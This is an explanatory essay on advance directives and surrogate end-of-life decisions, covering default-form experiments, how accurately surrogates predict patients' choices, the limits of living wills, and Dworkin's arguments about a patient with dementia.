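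How much Ruth's family should trust her later preference depends on which of these causes changed it. If she changes her mind because a doctor has explained what a feeding tube involves, her new preference is closer to a considered one. If she changes it during a miserable week in the hospital, the family should ask again when she feels better. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a hospital stay and was almost back to its old level three to six months later.

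A person's most recent preference isn't always the one they would stand by. In another study the essay describes, 18 women in a natural childbirth class mostly wanted to avoid anesthesia. During active labor their preference shifted toward avoiding pain, and after the birth it shifted back toward avoiding anesthesia next time. The women knew the most about the pain during labor, but the pain may also have kept them from considering everything else they cared about. A doctor should still have given anesthesia to a woman who asked for it during labor, since she had the capacity to decide.

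### What the form suggests

Some preferences may come from the paper. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, recruited 132 Philadelphia patients with incurable diseases of the chest between 2010 and 2012 and gave them real, legally valid directives. At random, patients received a form with comfort care already marked, a form with life extension already marked, or a blank one. They could cross out anything they disagreed with. Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, the results were:

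| Version of the form | Chose comfort as the overall goal | Refused a feeding tube |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 54% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 45% |
| Life extension already marked | 43% | 26% |

After patients returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained the trick, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of the 95 patients reconsidered. One named a different person to decide for him but kept his treatment choices, and the other never sent back a new form.

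Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may lack deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life, and that seems true of some of them. The gap between 77 and 43 percent implies that about a third of patients would choose comfort only if that box was already marked. But 43 percent crossed out life extension and asked for comfort, so they presumably had a real preference. The groups were small, and the larger trial reported in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) found a somewhat weaker effect. In that trial, 63.5 percent of patients chose comfort when the form favored it and 37.5 percent did when the form favored life extension, a gap of 26 percentage points.

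Patients who kept their answers after learning about the default may not have held those views all along. They may have found reasons for their choice after making it, or not wanted another conversation about dying. If people construct preferences when asked, the marked box helped shape theirs. Ruth's family should check whether she crossed out "tube feeding" to refuse it or signed a form that already refused it. Crossing it out would be better evidence of what she wanted.

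### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills have failed as public policy. They accept, for the sake of argument, that honoring a patient's earlier wishes would be desirable, but find that living wills meet none of the conditions for achieving this. People would have to write them, know what they will want, express it clearly, and get the document to whoever is deciding, and that person would have to understand and follow it.

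Most people don't write living wills. About 18 percent of Americans had one at the time. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 percent had one. Ignorance and procrastination explain part of this, but many people would rather leave the decision to someone they trust. In two large studies of American patients, 71 and 78 percent preferred to let their family and doctor make the final decision about resuscitation.

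People who write living wills often mispredict what they will want, and their preferences can also change. The essay cites a combined analysis of eleven studies in which 71 percent of preferences for life-sustaining treatment were stable over periods as short as two years. Wording also affects what people choose. When researchers described the same treatment to 201 older people in several ways, 77 percent changed their minds at least once. Recorded conversations about directives between doctors and patients lasted a median of less than six minutes.

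Even a settled preference is hard to put on a form. Early living wills were so general that they decided very little. Designers replaced them with detailed questionnaires, but these asked about more situations than people could understand. Later forms asked about values instead, and the answers were too vague to settle particular cases. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, they most often answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

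The document may then never reach the hospital. When researchers checked the charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before going into the hospital, only 26 percent of the charts recorded it accurately and 16 percent contained a copy. If it does arrive, families and doctors have to interpret it. They tend to regard it as irrelevant until the patient is hopelessly ill, when they would usually stop treatment anyway. The essay also cites evidence that directives don't help relatives predict a patient's choices.

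This is a strong case against urging everyone to sign a form, but a weaker one against Ruth's directive. Her niece could make sure the document reaches the hospital by carrying a copy, and the low number of living wills doesn't make Ruth's less accurate. Fagerlin and Schneider accept that a living will can suit someone whose illness is clear, whose crisis is near and whose wishes are strong and specific. If Ruth's doctors expect her to lose the ability to swallow within weeks, she may be such a patient. Their criticisms would apply much more strongly to the same form if she had signed it at 60, when she was well.

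### Whether care follows the document

Six years later, *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) reported better results. It covered 3,746 older Americans who died between 2000 and 2006, using interviews with people who had known them. About 30 percent had needed someone else to decide about their treatment because they no longer could, and two thirds of that group had an advance directive. So the people who needed directives had them far more often than the 18 percent figure would suggest.

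People usually received the care they had asked for in their living wills. Of those who had asked for limited care, 83 percent received it, and of those who had asked for comfort care, 97 percent did. This contradicts the claim that living wills make no difference, but the study wasn't a trial. People who write living wills may also choose doctors and relatives who share their views and who might have limited treatment even without a living will.

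Care is also more likely to match a directive when patients ask for what doctors would probably do anyway. Only ten people in the study had asked for all possible care, and five of them got it. Ten is too few for a reliable estimate, but in these cases following the directive would have required more treatment when families and doctors often want to stop. Even so, people who asked for all possible care were far more likely to receive aggressive care than those who did not.

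The reports came from relatives after the death. When a patient had needed a surrogate, about 80 percent of the people reporting had made the decisions themselves, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That gave them a strong reason to remember that the patient would have wanted what they chose, such as turning off a ventilator.

Trials of advance care planning avoid some of these problems, and their results are modest. *Communication Tools for End-of-Life Decision-Making in Ambulatory Care Settings* combined two trials that checked whether patients who died got the care they wanted. Structured help with conversations about end-of-life care raised the proportion who did by a relative 17 percent, which would be an increase from 60 in 100 patients to about 70. The reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. In a hospital trial, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*,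 92 percent of patients in the planning group left with a directive, compared with 33 percent of the others. The planning group also felt much less conflicted about their decisions. Feeling less conflicted is a benefit in itself, but patients may later reject choices they felt sure about.

In the 2020 default trial, changing the form changed what patients chose without affecting how many days they spent out of the hospital, where they died or what their inpatient care cost. The trial is poor evidence that doctors ignored the forms, though they may have, because nearly half the patients never returned a valid directive. Including those patients, 34 percent of people who received the comfort form chose comfort, compared with 22 percent of those who received the life-extending form. Even if doctors had followed every directive, they would have had reason to treat only about one patient in eight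 differently, and only if that patient lost capacity. Still, the wider evidence has disappointed former supporters of advance care planning. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) conclude that conversations held well before a decision is needed haven't improved later care as clinicians had hoped.

### Matching the document and matching the patient

Most of these studies compare the care patients received with what they had documented. Someone who writes a directive would also want to know whether the care matched what she would want when she received it. The 2024 study of people who died with a POLST form found that 99 percent received care in their last setting that matched the form. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30 percent of the time. Both figures can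 be right, because staff may follow orders almost perfectly even when the orders don't match what the patient wants.

To roughly estimate the combined effect of these errors, suppose that doctors follow a directive in 83 percent of cases, that the patient would still agree with it in 71 percent, and that there are only two options. If the two rates are independent, patients get what they would now want about 64 percent of the time. This includes the 59 percent of cases in which doctors follow a directive that still fits and the 5 percent in which they depart from one that doesn't.

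But the two rates are probably not independent. A daughter who knows that her mother had come to accept more treatment may persuade the doctors to depart from the form. A study that compares care with the document would count this as a failure, though the mother got what she wanted. A surrogate who can't accept that the patient is dying may also ignore a directive that still reflects the patient's wishes. The 17 percent of cases in which care didn't match a request for limited treatment could include many of both kinds.

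An advance directive applies once the patient has lost capacity, so nobody can check whether it still matches what the patient wants by asking. The studies of stability interviewed people who could still answer, and who could have rewritten their directives if they had noticed a change in their wishes. If Ruth is permanently unconscious, "what she would now want" means what she would say if she could briefly understand her situation. The best available evidence of that is what she said when she last could, so a directive that might be out of date can still be the best guide her family has. Dementia adds a difficulty, because a patient may express new wishes after losing the capacity to revise the old ones.

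### Which parts last best

A directive can record a person's treatment choices, their overall goals, the outcomes they would find unacceptable, and the name of a decision-maker. Researchers have mostly studied treatment choices. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of how older people's preferences change. Of the 48 preference measurements in those studies, 26 concerned treatments, four concerned general goals and three concerned how people wanted decisions made. Few of the studies included people over 80, and in the studies that recorded ethnicity, 89 percent of participants were white.

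Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between people's goals and their choices about particular treatments, even though someone can change her mind about antibiotics while still caring most about comfort. In one trial, patients who changed their goals also tended to change their minds about a heart pump.

Some goals look steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of various aims three times over 24 weeks. The importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 86 percent of them, and that of extending life for only 61 percent. Much of this difference reflects how popular comfort is. Each time, more than 80 percent of participants rated it as important, which left little room for change. If each person had answered at random, at the rates the study recorded, about 65 percent would still have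 given the same answer about comfort all three times, compared with fewer than 30 percent for extending life. Such a common preference is also less useful to a surrogate. If Ruth writes that she wants to be comfortable, her niece learns little that she couldn't have guessed, and still has to decide whether Ruth should get the antibiotics.

A surrogate learns more from statements about unacceptable outcomes, because people disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable and one statement can cover many treatments. The review of very old critically ill patients cites a study in which most of the seriously ill participants rated being incontinent, or needing a breathing tube, a feeding tube or constant care, as bad as death or worse. These answers are also the most likely to mispredict what people will later want, since those who come to live with these conditions may find them bearable. Statements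 about outcomes that rule out any experience, such as permanent unconsciousness, should be more reliable.

A patient who names a decision-maker does not have to predict what she will later want. Fagerlin and Schneider recommend this to patients who want some control over their future care. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Taking Care* (2005) also recommends it, arguing that nobody can fully know years ahead what care a patient will need, and that someone who has become dependent needs loyal care more than obedience to her instructions. Evidence about whether patients' wishes stay stable is not enough to support the second claim. A patient whose wishes had never changed might still prefer obedience, particularly if she doubted that her relatives would let her die.

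Researchers know little about how long people stay happy with the surrogate they named. In the first default trial, the only change that any patient made after the debriefing was to name somebody else. A surrogate can die, fall out with the patient or turn out to be motivated by an inheritance. But people can change their minds about ventilators without realizing it, while most will notice a falling-out with their surrogate. Ruth could refuse the tube if she becomes permanently unconscious and leave decisions about the other conditions to her niece, with a sentence or two about what she dreads. If she chooses her niece out of trust, not because she expects her to guess right every time, she should tell her so.

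## How accurately families and doctors predict a patient's choices

If Ruth leaves the decision about antibiotics to her niece, the law will usually require the niece to choose as Ruth would have chosen. Researchers have been testing whether relatives can do this since at least the early 1990s. On average, relatives predict the patient's choice correctly about two-thirds of the time, and a stranger who knows only what most people want can often do as well.

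### The paired-scenario experiment

Researchers test predictions with patients who can still answer, because an unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction is right. The patient reads about a situation in which she couldn't decide for herself and says whether she would want a treatment such as a ventilator. Her surrogate reads the same description separately and predicts her answer. Predictive accuracy is the share of her answers that the surrogate gets right. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, quote a typical scenario. The patient imagines that a major stroke has left her in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. She then says whether the doctor should try to revive her if her heart stops.

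*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006), a systematic review, combined 16 of these studies, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68 percent of the time. Doctors did worse in several studies the review cites. Doctors' errors matter too because, as Druley and Ditto (1993) point out, doctors influence decisions about life support even though families usually have the largest say.

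Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies that asked about dementia or similar conditions and found that agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71. In one of the weaker results, from 60 pairs, surrogates were right about half the time when the scenario was the patient's current health and only 30 percent of the time when it was cancer. Another review, which *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* summarizes, found that surrogates did better with extreme scenarios and when they had to choose between two options. They also did better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment, presumably because some had otherwise been answering a different question, such as what would be best for the patient.

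### Choosing a surrogate and talking to her

The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had told them what she wanted.

The finding about choice is not very surprising, because most people choose someone the law would have picked anyway, and they probably choose for love or trust rather than skill at predicting their wishes. The finding about discussion is harder to accept, but a randomized trial supports it. Ditto et al. (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had chosen, 91 percent of whom were spouses or children. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group had no directive. The other four groups first read a directive that the patient had completed, which covered either specific scenarios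 or general values, and two of these groups also discussed it with the patient. None of the four predicted significantly better than the group with no directive, for any treatment or in any scenario.

When the patient had never completed a directive before, discussion made both patient and surrogate more comfortable, and both felt that the surrogate understood the patient's wishes better. So Ruth's niece might come away from a long talk more confident but no more accurate.

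Some studies without random assignment are more encouraging. Among 300 pairs in a 1998 study that Clayton and colleagues describe, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. But people who have such conversations differ from those who don't, and the same study found higher accuracy among pairs with more education. A study of 2,750 pairs found that surrogates were less uncertain after discussion, but no kind of planning was associated with fewer errors. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, draws the same conclusion from earlier research: talking mostly makes surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. That could even do harm, because a niece who wrongly feels sure of Ruth's wishes may not ask Ruth's brother or look for an old letter.

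In an experiment with only 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted their own patient's choice correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The video may have helped the surrogates understand what the patients were being asked about. If the patients watched it too, it may also have pushed nearly everyone toward the same answer, which would raise agreement without teaching the surrogates anything about their patients.

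### Projection

Surrogates often assume that patients want what they would want for themselves, which psychologists call projection. Fagerlin et al. (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, studied 60 college students who each predicted a parent's wishes, and 361 older outpatients whose chosen surrogates predicted theirs. The students and surrogates also stated their own wishes, and their predictions were closer to these than to the parents' or patients' actual wishes.

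A surrogate can also project, assuming the patient wants what she wants for him. A son might refuse a ventilator for himself but want his mother to have one because he can't bear to lose her. In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) looked only at wrong predictions by surrogates of seriously ill patients. Of the 144 wrong predictions about whether to attempt resuscitation, 62.5 percent matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. Of the 294 about whether to extend life or relieve pain, 88.4 percent did. With two options, about half would match by chance if surrogates' wishes were evenly divided and unrelated to their errors. Projection could therefore account for most of the mistakes about extending life, but the evidence on resuscitation is much weaker.

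Relatives who project their own priorities onto patients may consistently choose more treatment than some patients want. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37 percent of patients and 52 percent of relatives prioritized a longer life. Patients were more likely than relatives to prioritize independence and not being a burden.

A surrogate can also understand a patient's values and still predict the wrong choice. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from different attitudes to risk. Ruth and her niece might agree that life on a ventilator would be dreadful and that recovery would be wonderful, but the niece might accept the ventilator for a one-in-ten chance of recovery, while Ruth would want at least a one-in-three chance.

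### Recommendations for an invented patient

In October 2026, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published an experiment with nearly 6,000 American adults. Each considered two invented patients, one with dementia and one without. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), the patient was always 85, unconscious and suddenly very ill, and had already depended on others for care. The researchers randomly varied other details, including whether the patient had an advance directive. These are the shares of scenarios in which respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment, as given by Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*:

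| Patient's directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

The experiment measured what respondents recommended, so it can't show how accurately they would predict anyone's wishes. There was no real patient whose answers the researchers could compare with theirs. It does show how often respondents went against a patient's written directive. They recommended against treatment for 59 percent of patients with dementia who had asked for it, but recommended treatment for only about 8 percent of those who had asked for comfort.

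Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, including Nicholas and Langa, also found that people relied on their own preferences when the patient's were unclear.

Real surrogates might follow a patient's wishes more closely, since they know the patient and have to live with the result. Psychiatric News notes that the vignettes also didn't give the patient's chance of survival or the severity of the dementia. Some respondents may have gone against a request for treatment because they assumed the treatment would fail.

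### Why a high score can mean very little

In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 percent of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Answering "refuse" for everyone surveyed would be right 75 percent of the time, so a surrogate who scores 75 percent on that question may not have shown any knowledge of the patient.

A study of stroke decisions, which shares the title *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* with the 2006 review, shows how large this problem can be. It asked 200 pairs about four choices. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 percent of the time overall, which sounds respectable. But the counts for three of the choices show that a stranger who always gave the patients' most common answer would have beaten them every time:

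| Choice | Surrogates' accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The drug tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or tPA | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% |

Researchers can correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

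Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In the first choice, 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted that 97.5 percent would. If the surrogates had assigned those predictions at random, they would still have been right about 95.1 percent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). They were actually right 96 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.18. For the fourth choice, about joining an adaptive trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did slightly worse than chance.

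Relatives can know something about a patient's wishes and still have a low kappa. When nearly all patients give the same answer, relatives have few unusual patients to recognize, and a handful of mistakes has a large effect on kappa. Only questions on which patients disagree can show how much relatives know.

### Predicting from what most people want

A stranger can predict a patient's choices from what most people want, but only if someone has found out what that is. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, tested this method on what appear to be the same 401 pairs of patients and surrogates as in the randomized trial. They predicted that each patient would give the most common answer. The surrogates' predictions were no more accurate, although most of them had known the patients for years.

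For *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) collected patients' answers three times over two years. Their model included only questions on which enough patients agreed. After two years, four of the original 27 questions no longer qualified and five new ones did. Every change in the majority's preference was toward refusing treatment. Both the original and updated models predicted patients' answers more accurately than surrogates making predictions at the time. Adding details such as age and gender didn't change that result.

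Shalowitz and colleagues used an even simpler rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise it predicted refusal. Many of the scenarios described the odds only in words, so the researchers took a negative description to predict refusal and a positive one to predict acceptance. The rule was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same scenarios. The researchers suspected that surrogates beat their usual 68 percent because many of these scenarios were easier than the ones left out. They expected a version that included patients' age, religion and other characteristics to outperform surrogates. Later researchers have pursued this idea with AI.

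These results make projection look more reasonable. A niece who assumes that Ruth is like her is generalizing from one person, but Fagerlin et al. found that surrogates who predicted their own preference were right more often than those who predicted that the patient would differ from them. Predicting what most people would choose is usually more accurate than projection. If 75 percent of people refuse a treatment and the niece is no more like Ruth than a stranger is, projection will be right about 63 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while always predicting refusal will be right 75 percent of the time. To match that, the niece would have to resemble Ruth much more closely than a stranger does.

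The majority rule has a serious defect, however, which its overall score conceals. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 75 would refuse a treatment and 25 would accept it, and compare the rule with surrogates who are right about three quarters of each group:

| Method | Right about the 75 who refuse | Right about the 25 who accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict refusal | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Surrogates | about 56 | about 19 | 75 |

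The rule and the surrogates have equal totals, but the rule is wrong about every patient who wants the treatment. Its kappa is 0, and the surrogates' is 0.43. A patient with ordinary wishes would do better with the rule, while one with unusual wishes would do much better with her family. Ruth's will suggests that she doesn't mind departing from custom, but her niece can learn little from her wish to save rivers about whether she would want antibiotics.

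The two kinds of mistake also differ in their consequences. Doctors can often stop a treatment Ruth didn't want, but if they mistakenly withhold one that would have saved her life, she dies. A family deciding whether to treat her pneumonia should not give both mistakes equal weight, as a single accuracy figure does.

### What the experiments count as the right answer

In these experiments, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the patient said when a researcher described a hypothetical illness. That stated preference is often about a condition she has never experienced, and it may change by the next interview.

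A participant, Ruth, might say she would refuse a feeding tube after a disabling stroke. Her niece, remembering how cheerfully Ruth managed after breaking her hip, might predict that she would accept one. The researchers would mark the niece wrong because they compare her prediction only with Ruth's answer. But if Ruth later had the stroke, could still make her own decisions and accepted the tube, the niece would have predicted that decision better than Ruth did.

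These studies can't show that statements are better evidence than behavior, because the researchers scored the predictions by assuming that the statements were correct. The success of the majority rule has the same limit, since the rule uses some people's answers about imaginary illnesses to predict other people's answers.

A better test would record the patient's own statement and the surrogate's prediction in advance, then see which came closer to the choice the patient made when facing the real decision with capacity intact. This would still leave out patients who never regain consciousness and the effect of grief on their surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate at the hospital than when answering a questionnaire.

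### How much leeway patients want to give

Many patients say they would rather give their families leeway to depart from their stated wishes, though the case for accuracy assumes that patients want surrogates to reproduce their choices. The figures of 71 and 78 percent given earlier come from *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000). They are the shares of hospital patients who, if they lost capacity, would want their family and doctor to decide about resuscitation rather than follow the patient's own stated preference. People who didn't want resuscitation were more likely to hand over the decision, perhaps because they expected their family and doctor to reach the same conclusion.

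Other studies also find that many patients want someone else to decide, though the figures vary. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73 percent of the older patients surveyed would rather delegate decisions about life-sustaining measures, and they named doctors as often as relatives. More than a third had never thought about such measures before. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54 percent of patients preferred a surrogate to decide, with a margin of error from 17 to 90 percent. The estimate rose to 71 percent when one study, which had reported just 2 percent, was left out.

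A patient who delegates a decision may still care what her surrogate chooses. Ruth might want her niece to decide because her niece will know things Ruth can't foresee, such as how the pneumonia is responding to treatment, and still hope her niece will consider what Ruth would want. Or Ruth might delegate because she hates thinking about the decision. Researchers who ask patients only who should decide can't distinguish these reasons.

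Patients have also chosen between a method that predicted their wishes more accurately and one that caused their families the least stress, and most preferred the more accurate one. A patient can have this preference and still want her family to decide. She might give her niece the final say, for example, and want the niece to use whatever helps her get the answer right.

Some surrogates don't try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Most liked the idea of a program that would predict the patient's wishes, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Five said they wouldn't use such a program because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative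 for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites another study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. These surrogates might depart from the patient's wishes even if they could predict them perfectly.

How much a surrogate's inaccuracy matters depends on how much leeway the patient gave her. If Ruth gave her niece complete leeway, a conscientious decision that Ruth wouldn't have made doesn't betray her, because she wanted her niece's judgment. If she gave none, a surrogate who is right two times in three is a poor substitute for written instructions, especially if Ruth wants something that most people refuse. A rule based on what most patients choose would predict her choice wrongly, and so would a niece with ordinary preferences who assumed Ruth shared them. Ruth should write down any unusual wish and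 say separately whether her niece may depart from it.

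## When a person with dementia now wants something different

So far, Ruth's niece has had to work out what Ruth would choose if she could. If Ruth develops dementia, she may lose capacity but still have wishes for years, and some of those wishes may conflict with what she wrote.

The best-known example is based on a real woman, Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. The neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met her when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known, according to Carter (2022) in *Advance Directives*. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now needed such treatment. He concluded that her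 doctors should let her die.

### Dworkin's two arguments

One of Dworkin's arguments is about autonomy. He set it out in a paper that predates his use of Margo, and it has four steps:

1. We respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values.
2. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority of a competent person's.
3. How her life ends is part of the life she was shaping while she could.
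4. So her last competent decision about it stands, even if she now wants something else.

Many people would reject the first step because they think we defer to people's choices only because people usually know best what is good for them. On that view, Margo's directive would have little authority, since people are bad at judging what they will want in conditions they have never experienced. Dworkin replies in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that we also let people smoke when they agree that smoking is bad for them, and let a patient give up treatment so that someone else can have it. If he is right, a directive can have authority even if it is poor evidence of what its author would enjoy.

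Dworkin defends the fourth step, which he calls precedent autonomy, with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, because he finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary also deranged him, and he begs while deranged, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. Dworkin's explanation is that the man is able to withdraw his earlier decision only while in his right mind. Later regret can't explain the difference, because he would regret the transfusion in both cases. Like the deranged man, Margo can't withdraw her earlier decision.

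Dworkin admits that this has austere consequences, since it would give a patient who pleads to live a right to have her pleas denied. He accepts that doctors may be unable to deny them, or may have other good reasons not to, but insists that they would then be violating her autonomy. He also requires that the patient actually made a decision, in the past, about her present situation. If Margo had been fiercely independent but had never written anything about dementia, her family could not claim to be respecting her autonomy by letting her die.

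Dworkin's other argument, from his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, is about what is good for Margo. He distinguishes a person's experiential interest in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones from her critical interest in having what she values come about, whether or not she experiences it. For example, a sailor may want his beautiful wooden boat preserved even after he can no longer sail it. Dworkin claims that critical interests matter more to how well a life goes, and that they remain a person's interests after she has forgotten them. So if Margo had a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia, treatment would add pleasant days to her life but make it worse as a whole.

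Much depends on why she signed the directive. If she expected dementia to make her miserable, she was wrong, and letting her die would not obviously serve any value she held. But if she thought life with dementia would be degrading even if it felt pleasant, her happiness now doesn't show that she was mistaken. Dworkin's welfare argument works only if she signed for this second kind of reason.

### Whether past interests should count

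The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a surrogate's decision can affect only the patient's present and future. Margo's old wish to avoid dementia has already gone unfulfilled, which may be sad, but nobody can change that now. Dworkin replies that this is true only of experiential interests. Giving a grown woman the doll she longed for at six is pointless, but one can still look after the sailor's boat for his sake.

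That reply works only if critical interests exist and outweigh the pleasures Margo would lose. Vogelstein, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, points out that several leading theories of well-being imply that such interests don't exist. If well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, for example, dying early can't be good for a happy woman. Even someone who believes in critical interests may doubt that they always outweigh other interests. If refusing treatment meant a year of agony before death, few people would say that Margo's old values made the agony good for her overall.

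The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska compares what the earlier and present Margo stand to lose, in unpublished work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The earlier Margo has a serious interest in how her life story ends, but a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well. The present Margo could lose everything she has. Jaworska would therefore treat her, because the earlier interest is real but the later one is more urgent. This seems a better answer to Dworkin than Dresser's claim that past interests don't count, because it lets the family care about what Margo used to value and still give her the antibiotics.

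Dresser accepts advance directives but wants limits on them. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she defends similar limits by citing the weaknesses of advance decisions and society's duty to protect people with disabilities.

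### Whether Margo is the same person

Dworkin assumed that the woman who signed the directive and the woman who now paints every day are the same person. He admitted that if this was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions. Some philosophers think that a person survives only as long as her memories, character and other psychological features are continuous enough. If dementia breaks that continuity, the directive is one person's instruction to let somebody else die. Dresser also used this argument.

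Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that one person may not control another's treatment, but they don't think this always invalidates an advance directive. If dementia is so severe that the patient has lost the mental capacities that make someone a person, they think the earlier person has something like a property right over the patient, much like people's right to decide what happens to their corpses. But a corpse can't enjoy music or feel pain, so they would need a further argument to extend this right to a conscious being.

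David DeGrazia questions an assumption behind some of these arguments, that someone who stops being a person must also stop existing. Human beings may fundamentally be conscious minds of a simpler kind, in which case Margo could lose the capacities of a person and still be Margo. That doesn't refute the psychological view, since dementia might still alter her psychology so much that a new individual replaced her. But hardly anyone acts as if this happens. If Ruth ceased to exist when her dementia became severe, her executor should start sending money to the river charity then, even though the woman in the nursing home was still alive.

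Jeff McMahan argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken, even if the same person exists throughout. The earlier Margo and the present one would then have little reason to care about each other's interests. McMahan still sides with the earlier Margo because she was rational and autonomous, her part of the life is longer and more unified, and he doubts that a patient with severe dementia has a strong interest in living on.

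Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects to McMahan that if weak ties reduce the concern that the two stages owe each other, they should also reduce the directive's authority. DeGrazia has suggested that someone can strengthen her stake in her later years by seeing them as a true part of her life story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can't create this kind of concern by choosing a story, just as a woman wouldn't gain it for a stranger by deciding that the stranger's life was part of hers.

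### What a person with dementia can still value

Dworkin grouped together the ability to have values and the ability to act on them, but a person with dementia can lose one and keep the other. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes his claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. A patient in the middle stages may forget what she was doing a minute ago but still believe that family matters and that people should help others. Jaworska thinks this is enough to give the patient's present interests authority. The patient may need a surrogate's help to act on her values, but many people need help with this.

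Carter summarizes Jaworska's three signs that a person values something and doesn't just want it: she thinks she is right to care about it, her self-worth is tied to it, and its importance to her doesn't depend on what she will experience. Suppose Ruth once wrote that she would rather die than depend on others, and now asks every evening whether her brother has eaten. If a biscuit and a cheerful song make her forget the question, she may only have been restless. But if she is ashamed at the thought of having let him go hungry, she still values him, and has a reason to go on living that she didn't consider when she wrote her directive.

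Someone who agrees with Dworkin can reply that these values count only if they are her own. Carter gives the example of a person on a powerful hallucinogen who announces convictions he would disown once the drug wore off. Perhaps dementia also produces values that don't belong to the patient. But dementia doesn't wear off, which weakens the comparison. And Ruth's love for her brother may be one of her oldest values, which she kept while she lost her wish for independence.

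Jaworska's argument doesn't clearly apply to Margo. She paints the same picture every day, which might mean that she values art, or only that she likes the feel of the brush.

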